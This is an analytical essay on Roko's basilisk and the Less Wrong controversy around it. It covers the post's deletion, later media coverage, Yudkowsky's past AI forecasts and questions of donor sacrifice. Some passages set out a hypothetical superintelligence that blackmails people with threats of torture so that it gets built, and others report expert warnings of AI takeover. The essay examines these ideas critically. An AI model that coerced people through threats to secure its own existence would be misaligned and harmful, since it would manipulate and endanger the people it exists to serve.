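Yudkowsky wanted a theory that gets this case right. Roko applied the same reasoning to a donor and an AI that doesn't exist yet. If the donor could predict the AI perfectly, the donor's decision to give and the AI's later decision to punish would be linked in the same way as the decisions of two copies that can predict each other.

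No human can predict a superhuman mind that well. If donors cannot check whether the AI would carry out its threat, its best option is to let them believe the threat and never punish anyone. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried.

The threat also has to benefit the AI. Suppose that threatening a group of donors makes a fraction p of them give in, that the AI gains B from each of these, and that it loses c by punishing each of the others. Its average gain per donor is pB − (1 − p)c. Against people who never give in, p is zero and the AI loses c every time. An AI that can predict who will never give in would leave those people alone. A donor is therefore safest ignoring such threats, as Yudkowsky said in his first reply to Roko.

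The basilisk has the same well-known flaw as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case hell is real. One can just as easily imagine a god, or an AI, that punishes people for giving in. Roko accepted this objection in 2020.

RationalWiki's editors added a list of about a dozen conditions that must all hold, including that the AI can reconstruct a dead person accurately and that the torture of a copy should matter to the original. Each further condition makes the story less likely, but a long list alone is not enough to dismiss it. Nine independent conditions with even odds would leave a probability of 1 in 512, close to the 1 in 500 or so that Roko later gave for the danger. Dismissing the basilisk on these grounds therefore requires putting some of the conditions well below even odds. Accurate reconstruction seems to be one of these, since most of what made up a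 dead person's mind is lost.

### Four hours in July

Yudkowsky's reply began, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told Roko, partly in capitals, not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail him in enough detail to give them a motive to do it. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to do this would know the necessary detail. He deleted the post and all the comments within about four hours.

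In the notice that replaced them, he said the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". Moderators deleted discussion of the subject on and off until the ban ended in October 2015.

Roko removed his own posts and left. He came back briefly a few months later to say he agreed the post should not be public and wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, or even about transhumanism.

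One user fought the deletions with blackmail. In *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours*, this user recalled promising to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% whenever somebody censored a post or comment, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting a harmful regulation passed. With 6.9 billion people alive in 2010, a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to about 6,900 expected deaths, though nobody could have measured the emails' effect. Yudkowsky did not give in, and the user claimed to have carried out the threat anyway.

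To outsiders, the affair looked like a leader keeping a secret doctrine of damnation from people who weren't ready for it. They had some reason to think so, because Yudkowsky told his readers that some thoughts were too dangerous for them and used his power over the site to suppress discussion of those thoughts. Even in 2014, when he explained why the basilisk fails, he said there were further obstacles that he would not discuss in case his reasoning had a hole.

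A leader who wanted to frighten people into giving would have spread Roko's argument, because it threatened donors who held back from causes like his own institute. Yudkowsky instead suppressed it and told people to ignore all such threats. But the post also criticized his design for a Friendly AI, so deleting it and the replies benefited him by removing that criticism.

Losing the replies did the most harm, because they included long refutations that readers still frightened by the post could no longer find. Some of these readers wrote to RationalWiki for help, because it was almost the only place that would discuss the subject. The site specialises in mockery, but its editors responded with a kind section of reassurance, which advised readers to spend time with people outside Less Wrong and, if that failed, to see a therapist.

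### From RationalWiki to Slate

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki. The editor wrote that Yudkowsky was protecting his followers from an idea too horrible to know, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The only evidence for this was Yudkowsky's behavior. Members could not easily correct the account on their own site because of the ban, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years.

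In June 2014 someone introduced the basilisk to the discussion site MetaFilter in a post called *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), which used RationalWiki's wording. A month later David Auerbach wrote about it in Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach said that at least some members believed everything the basilisk required, but he named none. He also quoted a friend's remark that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism", a petty insult that doesn't help establish who believed what.

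After that, the story spread independently of Less Wrong. The webcomic xkcd mentioned it, and a shared joke about it brought together Elon Musk and the musician Grimes. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* left the benevolent AI and its half-hearted donors out of its summary, describing only an all-powerful machine that might punish people who didn't help it to exist. Scholars relied on RationalWiki too. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s*, an article on the basilisk as a kind of implicit religion, cites RationalWiki's copy of the deleted post.

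Members resented all this. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), one of them complained that RationalWiki's editors had treated a single post as what everyone on Less Wrong believed, and its deletion as Yudkowsky's darkest secret. The member said that because RationalWiki ranked high on Google, every journalist who looked up Less Wrong found the story and repeated it. The member also mentioned "citogenesis", in which writers copy a claim from a wiki and the wiki's editors then cite those writers as proof.

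The complaint is fair about the early version, whose editors also misread Roko as promoting the institute's plans when he was attacking them. The article had improved by March 2021, when the editors said plainly that neither Less Wrong nor Yudkowsky held the basilisk to be true, though both accepted "almost all of the premises". They still left out Yudkowsky's view that a rational person ignores blackmail. This is the most important omission, because the other premises don't support the basilisk unless the victim gives in. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on a network of atheist blogs, calls RationalWiki "the definitive source" but still expresses uncertainty about how seriously members had taken the idea.

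### Nightmares, breakdowns and donations

Roko wrote that one person at the institute was so worried by this possibility that they had terrible nightmares. In Auerbach's article, this became a claim that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown, and Auerbach cited Yudkowsky as the source. A later critic of AI doomsayers repeated the claim in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. For a time, Wikipedia's editors also wrote that Yudkowsky had banned the topic because it gave some readers nervous breakdowns.

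Some members called this a fabrication, which goes too far, because Yudkowsky himself wrote of psychological damage to "at least some readers" in his notice. But nobody has produced a case of a breakdown. Years later, the person Roko had meant said in a private message, relayed by a Less Wrong user, that they had been anxious about this general sort of idea before and during a stay at the institute in 2009–10. They said that they would not have called it a breakdown, that nobody watching them would have noticed much, and that the anxiety had since faded. By March 2026, Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* was treating the reports of panicked users more sceptically.

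The only figures on how many people the basilisk worried come from a 2016 survey of Less Wrong's readers and former readers. Asked in the survey whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about it, 142 of 1,606 people (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. About a fifth had therefore felt some anxiety, which is more than members usually suggested. However, the question counted even slight anxiety, and respondents chose to take part. Many of them must also have heard of the basilisk after 2010, when critics and journalists were spreading it far more than Roko was.

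At least one former insider, Michael Anissimov, took the idea seriously, and said in 2013, after leaving the institute, that people were foolish not to. Some readers emailed RationalWiki in real distress even though they knew the idea was silly, but nobody has published a count of them. The editor who started the basilisk article, apparently David Gerard, said he did so because he could not keep answering people one by one, and that no more such emails had come since.

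There is even less evidence that the basilisk raised money. RationalWiki describes it as an argument that people should accept the institute's ideas or pay for them, but cites nobody who used it to ask for a donation or gave because of it. The closest example on record is Roko and his lottery tickets. Frightened donors might well have kept quiet, so this doesn't prove that there were none. Still, critics who say that Less Wrong used the threat of hell to raise funds are making a serious accusation with no example to support it.

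### Yudkowsky's explanation

Yudkowsky gave his account on Reddit, where his own ban on the topic did not apply. He said that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He had never thought that a Friendly AI would torture anybody, but he was shocked that Roko, believing he had discovered an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it. Yudkowsky also feared that somebody might repair the argument, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because he thought knowing about the argument could do nobody any good. Elsewhere he called the deletion "a huge mistake".

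Most of this fits what he wrote in 2010, when he was already telling people to ignore acausal blackmail (threats from an agent that cannot affect them physically), but it fits less well with his tone at the time. He warned that Roko might have given superintelligences a greater motive to do "extremely evil things", and only hoped that the ideas were false. A reader in July 2010 could not have known that he considered Roko's version obviously wrong.

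His general rule has some merit, since it is cautious not to pass on an idea that has no possible benefit and a tiny chance of doing serious harm. But the rule doesn't account for what happens when people notice that an idea is being withheld. Bostrom advised in a paper on dangerous information that the best response is often no response. Less Wrong's users usually voted silly posts down and forgot them, and they would probably have forgotten this one.

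Yudkowsky's treatment of one critic is harder to defend than the deletion. The critic had once accepted many of Less Wrong's ideas, was put off by the reaction to Roko, and built a popular reference site on the basilisk. According to RationalWiki's editors, who mark the claim as needing a citation, Less Wrong members then followed him around the internet calling him a liar. In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, the critic asked how to end the quarrel and said he had sometimes tried to correct errors on RationalWiki.

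Yudkowsky offered the critic a fresh start if he put a notice on all his blog posts saying that he had written them in a dark period of his life and now realised that Yudkowsky was "a decent and honest person with no ill intent". Most of the posts did not mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may have had good reason to feel misquoted, but he could have asked for corrections instead of a testimonial. The critic eventually removed most of the disputed material and added disclaimers to some of the rest.

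### David Gerard's part in the coverage

In 2024 the blogger TracingWoodgrains published *Reliable Sources*, a long investigation of David Gerard, who edited RationalWiki and had been an administrator of Wikipedia since 2004. The blogger warned readers that he was not neutral and had held strong opinions about Gerard for years.

Gerard's first RationalWiki article on Less Wrong was friendly, calling Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking and complaining mainly about a "personality cult". He joined Less Wrong in October 2010, wrote more than 3,000 comments there, and said it was far better than Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, for meeting people cleverer than himself. By 2014 he was calling much of Less Wrong repellent. Soon after the deletion, Gerard had predicted that the basilisk would appear in every history of the site. From 2013 he edited RationalWiki's article about the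 basilisk hundreds of times.

Two days after Auerbach's article, Gerard began editing Wikipedia's page on Less Wrong and became its most frequent editor. According to the investigation, he kept the basilisk prominent, removed favourable material, and worked to tie the site to neoreaction, a movement that wants to replace democracy with something closer to monarchy. He added a survey in which fewer than 2% of members called themselves neoreactionaries, but later questioned its reliability and deleted it, while giving neoreaction its own section.

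The sourcing was sometimes circular. Gerard helped his friend Elizabeth Sandifer with research and publicity for a book on neoreaction that cites RationalWiki's article on the basilisk. A friend of Sandifer's then wrote an essay about the book, and Gerard cited the essay on Wikipedia. He also told other Wikipedia editors that effective altruists, who try to work out which charities do the most good, kept recommending that people give all their money "to avert Roko's basilisk". The investigation gives no sign that he had evidence for this claim.

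Gerard declined to answer the blogger's questions, saying he could not see it as a productive use of his time. He had defended himself on Wikipedia, saying that he was following published sources, as its rules require, and that criticising a fringe movement is not equivalent to promoting one. This defence has some merit, since an encyclopedia should not let enthusiasts write their own entries, but it does not excuse citing one's own circle. Wikipedia's editors eventually barred him from editing about Scott Alexander, the best-known blogger to come out of Less Wrong, after a dispute over his conflict of interest.

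The investigation documents Gerard's actions better than his motives, because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit. Even some Less Wrong readers who disliked Gerard thought the blogger had speculated too much about his psychology. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also doubted that rationalists and neoreactionaries were as separate as the blogger claimed, and pointed to a recent party that Curtis Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, had held around a conference popular with rationalists.

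Yudkowsky deleted the post before Gerard had joined the site, and wrote the notice about psychological damage himself, so Gerard did not create the scandal. But Gerard probably had a lot to do with how prominent the basilisk seemed to newcomers. One reader who had enjoyed a few Less Wrong essays remembered checking Wikipedia and coming away thinking that Less Wrong was mostly right but weirdly fixated on the basilisk. The reader's friend had decided that everyone on Less Wrong was an idiot, apparently after reading only the same page.

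## Forecasts of doom and appeals for sacrifice

Hardly anyone believed in the basilisk's punishment. But the institute's staff did believe that somebody might soon build a machine that would kill everyone, and its ordinary appeals for money concerned that danger. Critics of these appeals objected that Yudkowsky had already given several dates for the Singularity, and they had passed. They also objected that people who think everyone's life depends on their own small group may agree to give up almost anything for it.

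Émile Torres, a former transhumanist who now campaigns against the movement, lists Yudkowsky's failed predictions in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Torres says that Yudkowsky "confidently declared" in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and soon changed this to 2025. According to Torres, he also predicted that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would kill everyone by 2010, and that his own team would build a superintelligence by about the same year. Torres did not invent these dates, but the list omits most of Yudkowsky's hedges, as well as the remark that looks worst today.

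### The dates and their wording

| Written | Forecast or target | Qualification | On Torres's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 essay | Computers match the brain in 2021 | "I'd like to do it sooner" | Yes |
| January 1999 | A "major storm" by about 2014 | Unless somebody builds AI first | No |
| 1999 | Nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | "My own guess" | Yes |
| October 1999 | The institute tests an AI in July 2007 | "Hoped-for timeline" | No |
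| January 2000 | AI by 2010, preferably by 2005 | "Not the most likely date" | No |
| January 2001 | The Singularity well before 2025 | Could be as late as 2020 | No |
| 2001 | The institute's AI between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | "Only a guess", dependent on funding | Yes |

The date of 2021 comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky wrote at seventeen. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity*, announced it to a mailing list along with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the essay's opening onto her blog. Yudkowsky started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. He argued that once AIs do the research, it will double every two years of their time, and they will think faster after each doubling. The first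 doubling would take two years, the next one year, then six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would in theory be infinite.

Yudkowsky then compared the speed of computers with an estimate of the brain's raw power and found that "the numbers match in: 2021". On a literal reading, the hardware catches up that year and the runaway ends four years later, which may be where Torres got 2025. Papworth was reminded of a joke statistic that Elvis impersonators were multiplying so quickly that they would make up a third of humanity by 2019.

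Torres is less accurate about nanotechnology. In the 1999 essay, which *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes at length, Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive in 2010. He thought that once it arrived, deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet, but he allowed for several rounds of "nanowar-and-regrowth" before that happened. He did not write that everyone would be dead by 2010. Still, the technology hasn't arrived, and neither has the "major storm" that Yudkowsky (1999), in *Major Technologies*, expected within fifteen years.

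Fear of nanotechnology also explains the 2010 target in *The Plan to Singularity*. Yudkowsky thought AI would probably have to arrive by then to beat more destructive technologies, though he thought it equally possible that both fields would move more slowly. In the same period he wrote that he did not "project" a date. He wanted the Singularity to come in 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of managing it "if someone handed me a hundred million dollars a year". He didn't get that funding, so the missed 2005 target doesn't count for much. The timeline in *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) is closer to a daydream. In it the institute, which did not yet exist, borrows the planet's spare computing power for a day and announces in a press release full of technobabble that it is testing an AI.

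The institute's 2001 forecast was more serious. Torres quotes "probably around 2008 or 2010" but leaves out the range, which ran to 2020, and the warning that it was only a guess. The missing words make the forecast more modest, but it still failed, because 2020 has passed too.

The remark that looks worst came in January 2001. A reader called Jim Fehlinger had noticed that Yudkowsky's predicted date for the Singularity kept getting closer, from 2035 to 2025 to 2008. Fehlinger would not have retired or paid off his mortgage by 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, told him not to count on escaping the mortgage, since his predicted range still went up to 2020, but said 2025 was "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could count on the Singularity by then.

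Yudkowsky moved his date earlier as he became more confident in his own designs, whereas failed prophets usually postpone their dates. His main reason was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Brain cells take only about 200 steps a second, so he thought the brain needed so many of them mostly for jobs that a fast chip could do one step at a time.

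Yudkowsky's first retraction came from the same confidence. After the institute opened, he added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* calling much of it obsolete, largely because he now thought a small private team could build the AI with fewer resources. His real retraction came later, when he declared on his website that everything he had written in 2002 or earlier was "completely obsolete".

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which admits to picking bad examples on purpose, objects that Yudkowsky had written a lot about why he was slow to see that AI was dangerous but, as far as the critic knew, nothing about why his dates were wrong. A defender pointed to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue that Yudkowsky published in 2021. In it he brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had expected self-improving AI in 2020 and nanowar before 2015. He grants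 that it is fair to mention this, but refuses to argue that because he got it wrong, nobody else can do better. This is a rather oblique admission of error. The dialogue also has an imaginary Hans Moravec present his real 1988 forecast, which put strong AI at around 2010. The institute's early dates were therefore not peculiar to a sect, since an established roboticist had published much the same one when Yudkowsky was eight.

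### How a tiny chance can outweigh everything else

The second objection would apply even if Yudkowsky had never named a year. Suppose a member has $1,000 to give, which would save one life if given to a health charity or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion if given to the institute. About 7 billion people were alive in 2010, so the gift to the institute would save 7 lives on average. The institute is the better choice by that measure, even though the money would almost certainly make no difference.

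If future people count as well, the gift far outweighs the health charity. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future provided humanity survives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth ten million lives. Even if the chance were ten million times smaller, at one in 10¹⁶, the gift would do as well as the health charity.

This calculation sets no limit on how much a member should give. The next $1,000 is worth about as much as the first, and so is the money for a holiday or the time owed to a partner. A short deadline keeps a doubtful donor from waiting for better evidence, and if only one small group is working on the problem, the donor can't support another one instead. Under these conditions, almost any demand on a member looks reasonable, and a member who refuses seems to be putting their own comfort ahead of everybody's life. Sincere people can put themselves in this position without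 a dishonest leader.

Insiders knew about the problem, which Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. Yudkowsky was sure that a sensible person would not pay, but he had no satisfactory rule that explained why.

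The calculation also assumes that a gift would do more good than harm. Its figure of one in a billion is a net reduction in risk. If the money lowers the risk by three in a billion in some ways and raises it by two in others, it saves the 7 lives calculated above. If it raises the risk by four instead of two, 7 lives are lost. One of the institute's larger donors said his money probably helped unfriendly AI somewhat, though he thought it helped friendly AI more. He may have been right, but nobody could measure such effects to the nearest billionth.

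Yudkowsky denied that his case depended on tiny probabilities. In an exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, he said the odds that badly made AI would wipe out humanity were "easily larger than 10%". He said he would drop the subject if somebody could show that they were under 1%, because other neglected dangers would then deserve the money more. This is a good answer about the size of the danger, and it gave critics a definite claim to dispute. But the chance that one donor or one small institute would change the outcome could still be tiny.

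cousin_it, the regular who had worried about people devoting their lives to Friendly AI, saw what this meant for a selfish person. Hardly anyone would give up all their own welfare to reduce their risk of dying from 10% to 9.99%. For an altruist, however, the same reduction is one in 10,000, which across 7 billion people comes to 700,000 lives. The argument therefore asks nothing of selfish members and nearly everything of conscientious ones.

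### Alexander Kruel's challenge

In 2010 a German reader of Less Wrong, Alexander Kruel, asked the institute's supporters how they knew any of the numbers were right. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* he wrote that he could follow many of their arguments but could not tell whether the whole was more than a "castle in the air". The estimates supported one another, and he could not find the data behind them. No outside body had examined the reasoning, yet people were giving considerable sums. Kruel said in the discussion that he donated to the institute himself.

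Kruel also wondered why Yudkowsky was the only fairly well-known person raising the alarm. Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky all knew about the idea of a Singularity. If the danger was so great, Kruel asked, why weren't they using all their influence to warn people, or giving everything they had?

Yudkowsky replied that Kruel should turn his doubts into a probability, multiply it by what was at stake, and put all his charitable money where the next dollar would do the most good. He said that refusing to judge was not a realistic policy. He argued that the lack of peer review proved little, because scientists had nothing to gain from reviewing very long arguments by outsiders. He attributed the experts' silence to how rare good reasoning was and how a single mistake was enough to derail it. He repeatedly told Kruel to read more, above all the debate with Hanson.

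Standard economics supports advising a small donor to give to only one charity, although the advice sounds fanatical. If one charity saves more lives per dollar than another, and the gift is too small to change that, splitting it between them saves fewer people. Kruel accepted this reasoning. He said that nobody with a hundred starving babies and food for ten should divide the food into a hundred useless portions, but he questioned whether the babies were real or only puppets.

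Kruel got no direct answer to that. He compared the institute to somebody who says that a particle collider has a 75% chance of destroying the world. He would ask such a person what independent experts thought, and would not be satisfied with "do you have better data than me". Another user objected that nobody can run an experiment on destroying the world, so people have to reason from known physics. That is correct, but Kruel would have been content with a list of the main assumptions, with a reference and a probability for each. In 2010 supporters kept sending him to the archives instead. One told him that he just wanted a brochure, which would have been a good idea for an organisation that was asking the public for money to prevent the end of the world.

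A worse fault in Yudkowsky's explanation for the experts' silence is that he could have given it whatever they thought, since anyone who disagreed could be one of the many people who reason badly. Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, was hard to dismiss in that way. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) went step by step through the institute's argument that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably have values that left no room for people. Goertzel said the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

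Kruel complained most strongly about the effect on members. He had heard that some of them had nightmares about evil AI, and he thought the published arguments were not nearly good enough to frighten people that badly and "ask them for most of their money". Yudkowsky had asked Kruel for much less. He suggested "a recurring Paypal donation that doesn't hurt", and advised him to let it fade into the background and make no larger commitment for the time being. He also told Kruel to avoid straining his willpower, advice that a cult recruiter would be unlikely to give a wavering member.

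Still, this was advice about motivation. Yudkowsky suggested that Kruel consider giving more once the first payments took no effort, and he held that all altruistic effort should go wherever it does the most good. His reasons for asking for little at first were practical, and he offered none why a member who wanted to give up everything shouldn't.

### What supporters gave up

The fullest reply to Kruel came from a donor who said he had provided more than 3% of the institute's budget that year on an upper-middle-class income. Anyone who saw the institute as a religion could point to some of his reasons. He wanted something that would save him from death and pain and help answer the question "Why?", and he saw nothing else that gave him hope. He also said that he was somewhat depressed and that his generosity came partly from not caring much about himself.

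In other ways he did not resemble a cultist. He put more into his savings than he gave to the institute. He thought it very likely that the institute would fail in every part of its mission, and he had chosen it by ruling out the alternatives. "Give me a better path and I'll switch my donations," he wrote. He added that he might change his mind if Bostrom's institute at Oxford publicly opposed it.

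Two years later, in the discussion about whether Less Wrong looked like a cult, Kruel asked whether people sacrificed their lives for the cause or only talked about it. One commenter answered that they had given up very important relationships to move to California. Another said that Muehlhauser, on learning about the risks, had realised he had to change his life completely. A third said they were too lazy to change anything except which charities to support. cousin_it thought there were "quite a few fanatics", and pointed to a list of people who were rearranging their lives to save the world. Others noted that many members were young and had little money to give yet.

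These are a handful of volunteers' stories, so they cannot show how common large sacrifices were. People also leave home and partners for ordinary jobs. But the insider who had written the post urging readers to take their ideas seriously later publicly recanted it, because he thought the advice had plainly harmed some people, including Roko.

According to Truthdig, the institute's successor, MIRI, does not match its employees' contributions to their retirement plans, because its leaders expect a superintelligence to kill everyone before the money would be any use. Yudkowsky had joked in 2001 about never getting a cent from Social Security. If Truthdig is right about the reason, the forecast costs employees retirement money that they will need if it proves wrong.

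Michael Wilson's confession about Christmas concerns guilt, not money. A hostile commenter on Carrico's blog, jimf, recalled it to explain why he distrusted the movement's projections. He inferred from it that the institute's followers thought a lone enthusiast could accidentally make a world-destroying machine, and he put the chance of that at "a fat zero".

jimf was working from memory and declined to look up the message. His evidence that others shared Wilson's view was that nobody had objected, and silence on a mailing list is weak evidence of agreement. Yudkowsky himself later called such laments a trap. Even so, the story shows what the stakes could do to somebody's picture of himself. An ordinary failed hobby project became a narrow escape for the human race, and the institute got the credit for the rescue.

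### Fanaticism and simple priorities

jimf thought that talk of existential risk was an invitation to fanaticism, and he quoted Bertrand Russell at length. Russell defined a fanatic as somebody who thinks one matter so important that it outweighs everything else. He also proposed a safeguard. If acting on a belief would be utterly disastrous should the belief turn out to be false, one should hold back. Burning heretics might have been a good deed if the theology behind it were completely true, but the slightest doubt made it a terrible one.

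"Utilitarian" replied that the rule would exclude too much if people applied it to everything they do. One person's political campaigning has perhaps a 0.00001 chance of changing a policy, he said, and the same goes for a donation to malaria or cancer research. A person who acted only when success was probable would do none of these things. He also gave an example that didn't involve machines. If $1 million would save a hundred times as many lives in Botswana as in San Francisco, he would send all of it to Botswana. He said most people would find that fanatical, but it doesn't mean he values the people of San Francisco any less or hates anybody.

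"Utilitarian" was right that devotion to one cause does not prove cultism. Someone with good evidence that a dam is about to burst is sensible to drop everything else. High stakes make a cause look like a cult only to people who have already decided that the danger is imaginary. He mentioned the search for dangerous asteroids, which he thought governments had delayed too long because they wanted too much certainty first.

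Russell's safeguard is still useful against acts that, unlike a wasted donation, would be disastrous. In *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky wrote that supporters should be ready to evade laws against AI development, and he considered moving the work to Australia or China. At the time he thought that building AI sooner would save the world from nanotechnology, but a few years later he thought that AI built in haste would probably end the world. If he had been able to carry out the plan, he might have done enormous harm with the best intentions. The stakes were just as high before he changed his mind as afterwards, so he could not have relied on them to decide which way to act.

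"Utilitarian" was not tied to the institute. He saw "serious flaws" in its leading figures and regarded it as a possible starting point for a larger effort. He said that if he came to think much less of their competence, he would look elsewhere, perhaps helping to pay for university professorships in machine ethics. The donor who answered Kruel was equally willing to leave. A believer who can name the conditions for leaving can accept that the danger is real without accepting whatever one group asks. It is unknown how many other supporters could have named such conditions.

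### The forecasts in December 2026

Every date in the table has passed. No nanotechnological war has taken place, the institute never built an AI, and the Singularity did not arrive before 2025, although Yudkowsky had told Fehlinger it would.

Critics who thought powerful AI practically impossible, as Carrico did, have done no better. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2010 Kruel doubted that anything could be much more intelligent than a person, rather than just faster, and that remains harder to judge. jimf's "fat zero" has held up because it was about a lone amateur at Christmas. When "Utilitarian" asked him for a number for the movement's wider projections, he replied that it would only give a false sense of precision, but a number would also have let people check later how wrong he was.

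Yudkowsky was right that machines would become very capable, but largely wrong about who would build them. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he still seemed to think in 2005 that a very small team of brilliant people could build such a machine with his theory. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", which a few programmers would create with some deep new insights and not much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on what a system has learned. *On Deference* judged that AI's progress up to 2022 fitted Hanson's view better, and this is still true. Goertzel had once estimated that his own design could bring about the Singularity for $5 million. The most capable systems came instead from companies that spend billions.

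AI's growing capability does not settle whether it will be catastrophic, but the people who think it might be are no longer a small circle around Yudkowsky. In November 2026, *"Sock puppets"* in Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay in November, *What practical challenges does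 global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

These warnings bear on Kruel's question about the silent experts. If their silence in 2010 was a reason to doubt the institute, their alarm now is a reason to take its fears more seriously. Yudkowsky's supporters cannot consistently cite the alarm as evidence while dismissing the earlier silence. Some of the people now raising the alarm also have ties to the original group. Christiano once wrote a paper with Yudkowsky, and many employees of AI companies have read his work or that of people he influenced. Hinton's opinion and the Chinese essay are better evidence that the worry has spread beyond that group. Christiano has again given a date, so people can compare his warning with events in November 2029, although three quiet years would not prove that the risk had been low.

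Torres and Goertzel could each form a view about superintelligence without deciding whether the institute treated its members like a cult. In the Truthdig article, Torres calls Yudkowsky's worldview "deeply anti-human" and denies that superintelligence is anywhere close. Yet Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, and wants a permanent ban on building one. Goertzel expected superhuman AI but rejected the institute's argument that it would probably be fatal.

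The spread of the warnings has changed the old pressure on members in one respect, because no single group can now plausibly claim to be the only one trying to help. In 2010 a frightened reader could find very few organisations working on the danger, and the donor who answered Kruel thought that most of the others only studied it. Someone with the same fears today can work for a government institute, a university or an AI company, or can campaign against those companies, though the stakes and the deadline may be as frightening as before.

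## Yudkowsky's account of how causes become cults, and how it held up

Yudkowsky agreed that a goal like saving the world puts a group at risk of becoming a cult. In December 2007, more than a year before Less Wrong opened, he published a series of essays on Overcoming Bias about how this happens. He argued that groups drift towards cultishness without anyone planning it, and that good causes drift as readily as bad ones. He thought both of his own causes, safe AI and teaching rationality, were in danger.

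### Drift as the normal state

*Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, from 12 December, starts with a news report alleging that Wikipedia's top administrators had a secret mailing list and had become obsessed with banning critics. They had supposedly banned one productive editor because an administrator decided that anyone so productive must be a spy.

Yudkowsky asked whether a wish to organise the world's knowledge attracts people with totalitarian tendencies. He thought ordinary human nature was enough to explain the problem. People everywhere side with their own group and overrate what they admire, so a cause can go wrong without any hidden flaw. He compared a group to a house that stays cooler than the outdoors only while the air conditioner runs. In his view, a group has to keep working to stay sane, and calling its cause "rationality" helps no more than hanging up a sign that says "Cold!"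 would cool the house.

He therefore thought "Is it a cult?" was the wrong question. In *Cultish Countercultishness*, from 30 December, he argues that you can't infer a group's other faults from its being a cult in the way you can infer from Socrates being human that hemlock will kill him. A group that praises its favourite idea too much may or may not be wrong about the idea, and may or may not deprive its recruits of sleep, so you have to check each separately. He calls cultishness an "attractor", a state towards which a system tends to move, because faults such as excessive praise and hostility to outsiders make one another worse. He complains that in online arguments one side finds an item on a checklist that fits and the other finds one that doesn't. Less Wrong's users did much the same with two checklists in 2010.

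Yudkowsky's theory can't be tested as it stands. Most groups with a cause never become cults, but get bored, quarrel over money or run out of volunteers. Yudkowsky could say that the healthy ones had made the effort, but unless somebody measures that effort beforehand, rather than inferring it from how the group turned out, no group can count against the theory. Much of what keeps groups sane may also not be deliberate effort. Most members have jobs, relatives and friends who don't share the cause and will tell them when they are being ridiculous.

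### The affective death spiral

The spiral starts from the halo effect, the tendency to assume that somebody with one good quality has others. People tend to rate good-looking strangers as more honest, for example. Yudkowsky thought the same thing happens with ideas. When an idea feels wonderful to somebody, they more easily believe the next claim in its favour. Believing that claim makes the idea seem better still, so they accept the one after it on even less evidence. Eventually they credit the idea with solving unrelated problems.

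Most admiration doesn't grow out of control like this. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one more to split. He used the same arithmetic in his account of self-improving machines. Suppose somebody has good evidence for ten favourable beliefs about a cause, and each favourable belief leads them to accept k more without evidence. If k is ½, they end up with 10/(1 − ½), or 20, half of them accepted without evidence. If k is 0.9, the total is 100, and if k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Nobody has measured k for a real group, but by this formula people can be badly deluded well before the process runs out of control.

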